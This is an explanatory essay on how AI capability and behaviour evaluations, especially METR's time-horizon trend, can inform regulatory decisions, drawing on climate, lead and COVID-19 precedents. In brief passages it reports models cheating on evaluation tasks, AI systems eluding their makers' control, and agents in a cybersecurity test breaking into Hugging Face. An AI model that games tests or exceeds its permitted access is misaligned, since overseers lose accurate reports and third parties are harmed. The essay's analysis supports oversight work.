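# How AI capability and behaviour evaluations inform regulatory decisions

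## AI evaluations and the decisions that depend on them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT acquires its abilities by training on enormous amounts of data, not from rules written by programmers. Its developers therefore do not know in advance everything it can do, and nobody can yet determine this by examining its internal workings, so developers give it tasks to find out. Governments now run such tests themselves or rely on companies' results, because officials need evidence to decide whether a model is dangerous or whether the company behind it has followed the rules.

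### What the tests measure, and who runs them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester has prompted and equipped it properly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives examples ranging from mathematical and legal reasoning to deception. In another example, testers give a model real software and count the security flaws it finds. In one competition, an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, found 77% of the flaws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Such a figure describes the whole set-up, not the model alone, because changing any part of the set-up may change the score. Carro and colleagues list the conditions that define a test, including the exact version of the model, its settings, its tools and the amount of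 computing it may use.

A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it flatters users, deceives them or refuses a harmful request. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls these tendencies propensities and illustrates them with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best on average. A reckless model would choose the chance of $500, and an overcautious one would choose the certain $10. The researchers deliberately wrote easy questions for their experiments, because a wrong answer to an easy question is evidence more of the model's tendency than of its skill.

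The formulas for capabilities and tendencies also differ. Psychologists who design exams often write the chance that a candidate succeeds at a task as P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition from failing to passing, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. For tendencies, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where A is a scaling factor, so that success is likely only while the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A rule on capability can therefore set a single threshold, whereas a rule on behaviour may need both a lower and an upper limit, because a model is defective if it refuses either every chemistry question or none.

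Regulators will often want evidence of both capability and behaviour for the same hazard. With deception, a capability evaluation tests whether a model can deceive people when told to, and a behaviour evaluation tests whether it deceives a customer unprompted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both as necessary, since officials can learn what harm is possible from a model's dangerous abilities and how likely that harm is from its propensity to use them.

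The companies that train AI models do much of the testing themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models grow more capable. Governments test through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a separate platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Independent evaluators such as METR and Transluce also test models. The independence of outside testing is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI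 Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on outside assessors that companies pick. This overlooks AISI's testing, but it is close to accurate for what the American public can see, because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

### Five decisions

Officials must first decide when to act, by judging whether models' abilities, or the harms they cause, have grown enough to justify a rule. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a rule made too early may entrench an ineffective remedy, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

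A government that does act must specify which models its rules cover. Under President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that measures how well models can attack computer systems. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for a harder one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

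The decision whether to permit a model's release has higher stakes, but the US order gives no official the power to make it. The order expressly creates no licence and only invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before selected partners receive it. So developers decide. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would help, so a regulator who needed proof of danger could have taken the same results as a reason to do nothing.

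After release, officials may need to know whether a developer has complied with the law or with its own commitments. This often requires assessing the developer's conduct, specifically whether it ran the tests it promised on the version it sold and reported what it found.

Governments must also decide what to publish about their tests. On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had finalised its voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported that the text was still secret in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy is defensible because attackers could also use methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the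 quality of the tests.

### The argument that regulation needs measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published before ChatGPT's release, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) asked governments to build their own capacity to measure AI. They observed that officials manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic data, but had nothing comparable for AI and relied on convening experts, which was slow. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to show changes.

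Whittlestone and Clark used face recognition as their model case. In 2018 an academic audit called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. These audits were occasional, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of results that officials could use to check products against regulation, rank them publicly and get early warning of new abilities. They accepted that contractors might do some of the work, but wanted the state to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, partly so that it would acquire staff who understood the technology.

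They also predicted that if governments declined, companies would exploit the gap to deploy products that harmed other people, unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried and uninformed laws, and private money would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Five years later, the record is mixed. It is not a clean test, because the UK and the US did set up institutes of roughly the sort they had in mind. Judging by the Federation's complaint, the prediction about private measurement has held up best. The prediction about hurried lawmaking fits the US government less well. After alarming reports in 2026 of AI systems that eluded their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

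Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to test what any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' systems. This part of their proposal has dated. It suited face recognition, but it works much less well for a model that can break into computers, because an attacker can buy the model on the same day as the inspector. This is presumably why the 2026 order seeks access before release.

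Jacob Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument, using examples from climate policy, food safety and COVID-19 to identify three uses for measurement. Steinhardt works at Transluce, which builds evaluation tools, so he has a stake in the conclusion. Measurement can guide strategy, as the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide did for climate policy. It can also change incentives. Once satellite images showed which operator's site was leaking methane, operators began to repair major leaks within days. Finally, it can make rules possible, as the chassis dynamometer did for US fuel-economy standards. This machine simulates the resistance of the road so that regulators can test every car under the same conditions.

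His second lever is lower cost. Cheap wind and solar power made clean energy attractive to buyers who had no interest in the climate, and electric cars let drivers cut emissions while giving up less convenience. The table lists his precedents beside the AI counterparts he proposes, including METR's measure of how long a task an agent can complete on its own and the research group Epoch's figures on the computing power used in training.

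| Purpose | Precedent | Counterpart in AI | Status according to Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orient strategy | Global temperature and CO₂ records | METR's time horizons, Epoch's reporting | Exists |
| Shift incentives | Satellite images of methane leaks | Public benchmarks for flattery and deception | Needed |
| Enable rules | Chassis dynamometers | Compute accounting, evaluation standards | Needed |
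| Make good practice the cheap default | Wind and solar power, pasteurisation | Cheap evaluation of agents | Needed |
| Dissolve a trade-off | Electric vehicles | Audit tools that protect company secrets | Needed |

*Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) points to a gap between the technical tools that regulation assumes are available and those that exist.

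The precedents only partly support the argument. They are all successes, and it took a statute, not just a dynamometer, to oblige carmakers to act. Steinhardt can fairly claim that the statute would not have worked without the instrument, which is hard to dispute for fuel economy. Climate policy also had an advantage that he acknowledges. Scientists knew to measure carbon dioxide because the causal chain from emissions to warming was clear. It is much less obvious what to measure for AI.

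### Rules that need no capability score

Many legal rules don't depend on testing what a product can do. Under a liability rule, a court can make a developer pay for damage regardless of how its model scored on evaluations. A security rule can require the developer to protect its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. A process duty can require it to keep records, report accidents or register its systems. In *AI safety and governance*, Hadfield favours registration for powerful systems because it would let governments see what companies already know about how their models behave.

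*AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, gives another reason to distrust the scores themselves. A test can show that an ability is present, but hardly ever that it is absent. Suppose testers try to make a model lie in a hundred situations. A single lie is strong evidence that it can, but finding none shows only that it did not lie in those situations. Even a model that lies in 2% of such situations would tell no lies in the test about 13% of the time. Testers also don't know the full range of a model's abilities, so they cannot say how many they have missed. CFG therefore recommends liability, controls on AI hardware and internationally supervised research facilities alongside testing.

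CFG's examples come from an older model, GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT and gave absurd answers when users asked it to repeat odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Testers still face the same difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. AISI, which tests AI systems, has said that it will not designate any system as "safe".

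These are reasons not to treat a clean result as a certificate of safety, but the alternatives also need evidence. Someone who sues a developer must show harm and connect it to the model. Where the law turns on negligence, they must also show what the developer knew or should have known, and the developer's own test results are the natural evidence for that. A security rule is worth little unless inspectors can check whether the model weights are protected. Registration is a way of gathering information. The voluntary pact of 2026 lacks this kind of evidence because the administration has not said how it will monitor what the companies do, so the public has little way to tell whether they are keeping to it.

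This reply does stretch the word "measurement". An incident log is not a benchmark, and a regulator with good logs and no benchmarks might do well enough against harms that are frequent and modest. The disagreement is about harms that are rare and severe. Damages and incident reports come after the event, and compensation is a poor remedy for an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. A capability test is incomplete, but it provides some of the little evidence that anyone can have beforehand.

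### What makes a measurement usable

For a regulator to use a score, it should be accurate, repeatable, affordable to produce, attributable to a responsible party and tied to a legal consequence, so a score can interest scientists without being useful to a regulator. Car crash tests come close to meeting each of these criteria. US government researchers crash cars with dummies inside into walls, analyse and publish the results, and prescribe national safety standards. ABC News contrasts this practice with the testing of AI.

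Accuracy covers both statistical error and construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Someone other than the test's maker must be able to check both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the US order because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

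The dynamometer made fuel economy measurements repeatable. Repeatability is harder to achieve with language models, since rewording a question can change the answer. Developers also largely define how to measure their own systems, so one company's score is hard to compare with another's. The EU AI Act requires evaluations with "standardized protocols and tools", but Steinhardt remarks that this requirement is difficult to enforce without reproducible sets of tests.

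The cost of evaluations determines whether a regulator can test every model or only a few. Tools are making the work cheaper, but METR often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations. Compliance costs are also a greater burden for start-ups than for large firms. One proposed solution, discussed in a conversation on Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, is to use "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once cheap tools for complying with it exist.

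An AI evaluation may not show who is responsible for a system. In climate regulation, a satellite image of a leaking well can be traced to the well's operator, unlike a reading of carbon dioxide over the whole planet. Responsibility for an AI system can be harder to trace because one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third deploy it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can also remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. A test of the original model then does little to establish who should answer for the altered copy.

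Whittlestone and Clark warned that the natural way for their proposal to fail was for the measurement body to have no connection to the right parts of government, so that its findings fed into no particular decision. The US order only partly avoids this problem. A high enough score on the NSA's benchmark makes a model a "covered frontier model", but developers don't have to submit their models for assessment or hand over those that qualify.

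## Measuring a trend to decide when to act

A single score describes one model at one moment. Officials judging whether a rule is urgent also need to know how fast scores are changing, which requires repeating the same measurement by the same method for years. Whittlestone and Clark called this "monitoring" and argued that governments should do it for AI. Climate scientists and public health agencies have done it for much longer, with very uneven effects on policy.

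### The carbon dioxide record

In March 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii where the air arrives from the open Pacific. His first reading was about 313 parts per million. Separating the trend from the seasons was hard. Northern plants take up carbon dioxide in summer and release it in winter, so the level at Mauna Loa swings by about 6 parts per million within a year, while the underlying rise in the early years was less than 1 part per million a year. A comparison of one May with the following September would have shown carbon dioxide falling. To see the rise, Keeling had to compare each month with the same month in other years, using an instrument whose calibration hardly drifted.

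The annual average concentration of carbon dioxide was 316 parts per million in 1959, 364 in 1997 and about 425 in 2024, and the yearly rise has roughly tripled since the 1960s. In 1965, scientists including Keeling warned the White House in a report of the President's Science Advisory Committee that burning fossil fuels could change the climate. Yet the first international agreement with binding limits on emissions, the Kyoto Protocol, was not adopted until 1997 and entered into force in 2005. It required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels, but the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it.

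Part of the delay had scientific causes. Keeling's data showed that carbon dioxide was accumulating, but not how much warming would follow. In 1979, the meteorologist Jule Charney led a report for the US National Academy of Sciences that gave an influential early estimate of about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C, for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the eighteen years between that report and Kyoto. Cutting emissions was expensive, much of the benefit would go to other countries and later generations, and no level of carbon dioxide automatically required anyone to act. The measurements themselves were also vulnerable to budget cuts, which interrupted them for some months in 1964.

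### Lead in petrol and lead in blood

Lead regulation moved faster, partly because surveyors had measured lead in people's blood. Between 1976 and 1980, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey sent mobile clinics to 64 places across the United States and tested nearly 10,000 people. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that the average blood lead level had fallen by 37% over the survey, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. In the same years, refiners roughly halved the amount of lead they put into petrol, because new cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun to limit lead in other petrol.

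Two falling curves are weak evidence by themselves, and this survey was designed to describe the nation's health, not to measure a trend. Its clinics visited different towns in different years, so if they happened to reach the most polluted towns first, the average would have dropped even if nobody's exposure had changed. The lead industry raised this kind of objection. Annest and colleagues answered it by adjusting for age, race, income, region, season and town size, and the decline remained. A panel of statisticians that reviewed the dispute for the EPA also accepted that the decline was real and that petrol was a likely cause of much of it.

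The finding was useful because in 1982 the Reagan administration was considering whether to relax the limits on lead in petrol to help refiners. The EPA tightened them instead, and in 1983 a federal appeals court said the evidence would have justified a complete ban. In March 1985 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 by July and to 0.1 by January 1986, a reduction of 91% in less than a year.

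The survey gave the EPA a basis for defending a specific limit on lead in fuel, which Keeling's record did not provide for carbon dioxide. Because the survey linked lead in fuel to lead in blood, the agency's economists could calculate how many children a given limit would bring below the level that doctors considered dangerous, and then estimate how much this would save in medical care and schooling. They put the rule's cost in 1986 at about $600 million and its benefits at well over $1 billion, even without counting its effect on adults' blood pressure. A later round of the survey provided a check on the policy, showing that the average blood lead level had fallen to 2.8 micrograms by 1988–91. The survey was only part of the reason for the rule, because doctors had been gathering evidence of harm to children for decades and refiners already knew how to make unleaded fuel.

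### COVID-19 tests and automatic triggers

An epidemic leaves much less time. In early 2020 infections in many countries doubled every few days, so they could grow tenfold during a fortnight without data. The United States lacked good data for most of February. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent test kits to state laboratories in the first week of the month, but many laboratories found that the kits gave inconclusive results even on clean samples, because of contamination and a design fault. Most samples then had to go to the agency's own laboratory in Atlanta, which tested mainly travellers and their contacts. Officials saw few cases but could not tell whether few people were infected. Federal agencies did not let laboratories drop the faulty component and use their own tests until the end of February.

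Even with working kits, the number of reported cases is roughly the number of infections multiplied by the share of infected people who get a test. Suppose 10,000 people in a region catch the virus each week. If testing reaches 10% of them in the first week and 20% in the second, reported cases double from 1,000 to 2,000 although the epidemic has not grown. If the share tested halves while infections double, reported cases stay the same. Tracking the proportion of tests that come back positive partly guards against this error, but that proportion also changes when the rules on who may have a test change.

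The UK's Office for National Statistics avoided the problem by swabbing people in randomly selected households, whether or not they felt ill, from April 2020. This let it estimate the infected share of the whole population. In late March 2022 it estimated that about 1 in 13 people in England were infected, one of the highest figures of the pandemic. Days later the government ended free testing for most people. Reported cases then became a much less useful guide to infections, but officials could still compare the survey's figures with the previous month's. The survey was expensive, and its results came a week or more late, which matters when infections double in days.

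Germany went furthest in tying policy to measurement. Under its "emergency brake" law, passed in April 2021, restrictions began automatically in any district that reported more than 100 new Covid-19 cases per 100,000 residents over seven days, for three days in a row. They included a night curfew and limits on private meetings. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. The restrictions lapsed once a district had stayed below 100 for five working days. Because parliament had settled the response in advance, officials did not have to argue for restrictions in each district.

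The rule could penalise a district for testing more, because the reported rate depended on how many infections were found. In a district of 200,000 people with 360 infections in a week, testing that finds half of them gives a reported rate of 90 per 100,000, so shops operate as normal and there is no curfew. If testing finds 60%, the rate is 108 and the curfew begins. Vaccination also weakened the link between infections and serious illness, and in September 2021 parliament made hospital admissions the main measure. The Constitutional Court upheld the emergency brake that November. It is uncertain whether the brake did much good, because national case rates peaked within days of its start, too soon for it to have been the main cause.

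### METR's time horizon

For AI, the closest thing to Keeling's curve is the time horizon, which METR has published since March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. (A geometric mean multiplies n values and takes the nth root, so one very slow person distorts it less than an ordinary average.) It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. Researchers then connect the model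 to suitable tools, test different set-ups on a small group of practice tasks, and run the model six times on each task in the main set. They also look for runs in which the model gained its score by cheating.

The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve of the kind exam designers use, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is P = σ(β · log₂(h/t)), where σ is the logistic function, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, it has a 35% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 77% chance on a half-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

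Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. For 2019 to 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months. More recent models have improved faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before METR's November update.

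A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from contractors who are new to the material, and METR compares them to a new hire more than to someone who knows the project, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can replace an employee for two hours. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on each task can differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

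### How good the latest figures are

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because there are too few hard tasks. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. The human times for the long tasks are also less reliable, because METR (2026) had measured them for just 5 of its 31 long tasks when it revised the collection in January.

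Later models have exceeded the range the test can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month it could not produce a sound figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the result at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if the researchers leave those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. In November METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

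The doubling time has proved more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Plausible errors in those times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR overstates every task's length by the same factor, every model's horizon rises by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with difficulty would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, and ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data.

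Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth of past years may have come from models passing through this easier range. Above it, difficulty rises with task length much as METR assumes, so the finding affects the interpretation of past growth more than the reliability of recent figures.

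The larger dispute is about whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For the leading models of September 2026, an extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. Matching the same models shrinks the gap to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also considers the objection that some real assignments may be impossible for anybody, which would sharply lower an 80% horizon. Still, these objections would have to explain a very large gap, and METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks also suggests that a gap exists.

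The November update also supports this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful, although METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. How much the gap matters to a regulator depends on the hazard. Hacking is rather like METR's tasks because an attacker learns at once whether the attack worked, but running a research programme is much less like them.

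### Other trends, and who uses them

AISI measures trends for British officials. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that time, models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024.

Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025 it reported that the best models' scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The evidence for a further acceleration in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did in 2022–25. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till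 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a change in trend at that point. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the chance to write at greater length while working. Both indexes let models do this, but pretraining loss does not capture how well they use it.

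For Anthropic alone, however, METR estimates that capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier pace since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026). The findings need not conflict, because one company can speed up without changing the industry-wide trend. They show how much the answer depends on which quantity the official picks and whose models are included.

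Governments have so far used these trends as background. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned, discusses them, and AISI uses its figures to inform British ministers. But neither the EU's AI Act nor the US order of 2026 imposes a duty when a trend reaches a certain point. The Act uses a fixed amount of training compute, and the order uses a model's score on a classified benchmark.

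The closest equivalent to Germany's emergency brake is a proposal from industry. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared limits and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing the limits on loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Techkoll reports that this stage has produced large gains on Epoch's index with almost no change in loss. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.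 Both men work for companies that the limits would bind, so their choice of measure deserves scrutiny.

### From a trend to a deadline

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will reach a level of concern H in t = d × log₂(H/h) months, where h is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. The logarithm is the number of doublings left.

Suppose officials want a law in force before models can do software tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. They start from Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The target horizon is about 14 times as long (H/h), which is 3.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the models would arrive in 27 months, in spring 2028. At four months per doubling, they would arrive in 15 months, around May 2027. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

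| Horizon in February 2026 | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 35 | 20 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 27 | 15 |
| 66 hours (high end) | 9 | 5 |

The time legislatures take varies about as much. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect just under a year later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, 51 months later. If lawmakers had begun in February 2026, a law at California's pace would be ready in time on either central estimate, but one at the EU's pace would be late in every case in the table.

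Rearranging the formula shows that if a law takes L months, lawmakers must begin when the horizon reaches H/2^(L/d). For a law that takes 12 months, that is about 51 hours with the slower doubling and 21 hours with the faster. For one that takes 51 months, it is about one hour with the slower doubling and 90 seconds with the faster. Few parliaments would have opened debate on an AI law because a model could do a 90-second task. When growth is this fast, a slow legislature has to act on evidence that looks trivial or, as Germany did, pass the rule early with a trigger in it.

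The formula also shows which errors matter most. If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, which is four or seven months. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole interval in proportion. The doubling time is the more reliable figure, at least as a description of the past, but it may not hold in the future. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who has since joined METR, raised her forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. She did not take the 12 hours literally, and one noisy estimate cannot establish how fast the horizon is growing. But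 officials who had relied on the same trend would have had to revise their timetable after seven weeks.

### What the older cases lack, and what they offer

The choice of 167 hours in the example was arbitrary. Charney's report estimated, with an error range, how much warming a rise in carbon dioxide would cause. The EPA could use the grams of lead in a gallon of gasoline to estimate the micrograms in a child's blood, and from that the chance of harm. There is no agreed equation for converting a time horizon into a probability of damage. A model that can write accounting software for a month may be harmless, while one that can find a serious flaw in a hospital's network in two hours may be very dangerous. Officials can make the time horizon more relevant by measuring it on tasks from a single hazard, as AISI does with cybersecurity, but they would still need evidence on how often attackers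 use models, how defenders respond and how much damage follows. Reports of actual incidents would serve the same purpose as the blood samples in the lead survey, which was persuasive because it linked lead in blood to lead in gasoline.

A second difference is that a gas analyser can measure 600 parts per million as easily as 400, whereas a set of tasks can no longer measure progress once models can do nearly all of them. Metavert counts only 5 tasks out of 228 that take people 16 hours or longer. Replacing tasks is slow and expensive. If three professionals each attempt the same 167-hour task, METR must pay for about 500 hours of skilled work to learn how long that one task takes. METR also has to retest older models whenever it changes the collection, to keep the series comparable. In January it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

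The COVID-19 experience applies more directly to AI evaluations. A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its ability. If testers become more skilful, or allow each model more computing time, the trend steepens even if the models' underlying ability has grown no faster. As in the British household survey, testers can correct for this by keeping one set-up fixed and running it on every model. They can then separately make the strongest attempt possible to find out what the newest model can do. The trend also depends on which models are tested. METR tests the models it has time for and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones, so a gap in its chart is weak evidence about the state of the art.

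Whether a model met a German-style trigger based only on its time horizon could depend on how cheating is scored. If the trigger were 167 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been at least 15 months away from it in June 2026 with cheating counted as failure, but already past it with cheating counted as success. A law would have to specify the scoring rule in advance, name somebody to settle disputes about it, and let officials replace the measure when it stops being useful, as the German parliament replaced case rates with hospital admissions after less than five months.

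A legislature that wants to act on a trend also needs access to the data behind it. Other scientists checked Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements by taking their own air samples, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence about the pace of AI. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it might help competitors. A legislator who used that assessment to decide when to act would have to trust both organisations about the evidence that was removed.

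## From a test score to a finding a regulator can use

There is no agreed way to convert METR's time horizon, or most other AI test scores, into a probability of damage. Officials who want to use a score have to reason from it to a risk. This involves naming the harm, choosing tasks that represent it, getting the model to show its full ability, scoring the results, stating the uncertainty, comparing the figure with a threshold, and inferring what would happen in the real world. Doing the later steps carefully does not correct an error in an early one.

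Errors also compound, so several tolerable flaws in a test can together produce poor evidence. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) imagines a test of AI agents that loses 30% of its valid signal through badly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through unreliable marking. If the losses are independent, at most 42% of the signal remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic, and nobody can measure "valid signal" to the nearest percent.

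### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

Testers need a specific scenario, such as "an unskilled criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network", because "cyber risk" alone is too vague to test. They can then work out what such a person would find hard and check whether the model helps with it. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle an earlier question first: which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. Officials have no reason to pay for a test if they would make the same decision whatever the score.

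Evaluators do not test for harms that nobody has listed. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In October 2026, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing models, especially because risks now emerge while a model is still in development. AISI set out the practices it considers most urgent as a contribution to industry standards, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

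In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo is an independent evaluator that wants closer access to developers, so this conclusion serves its interests, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

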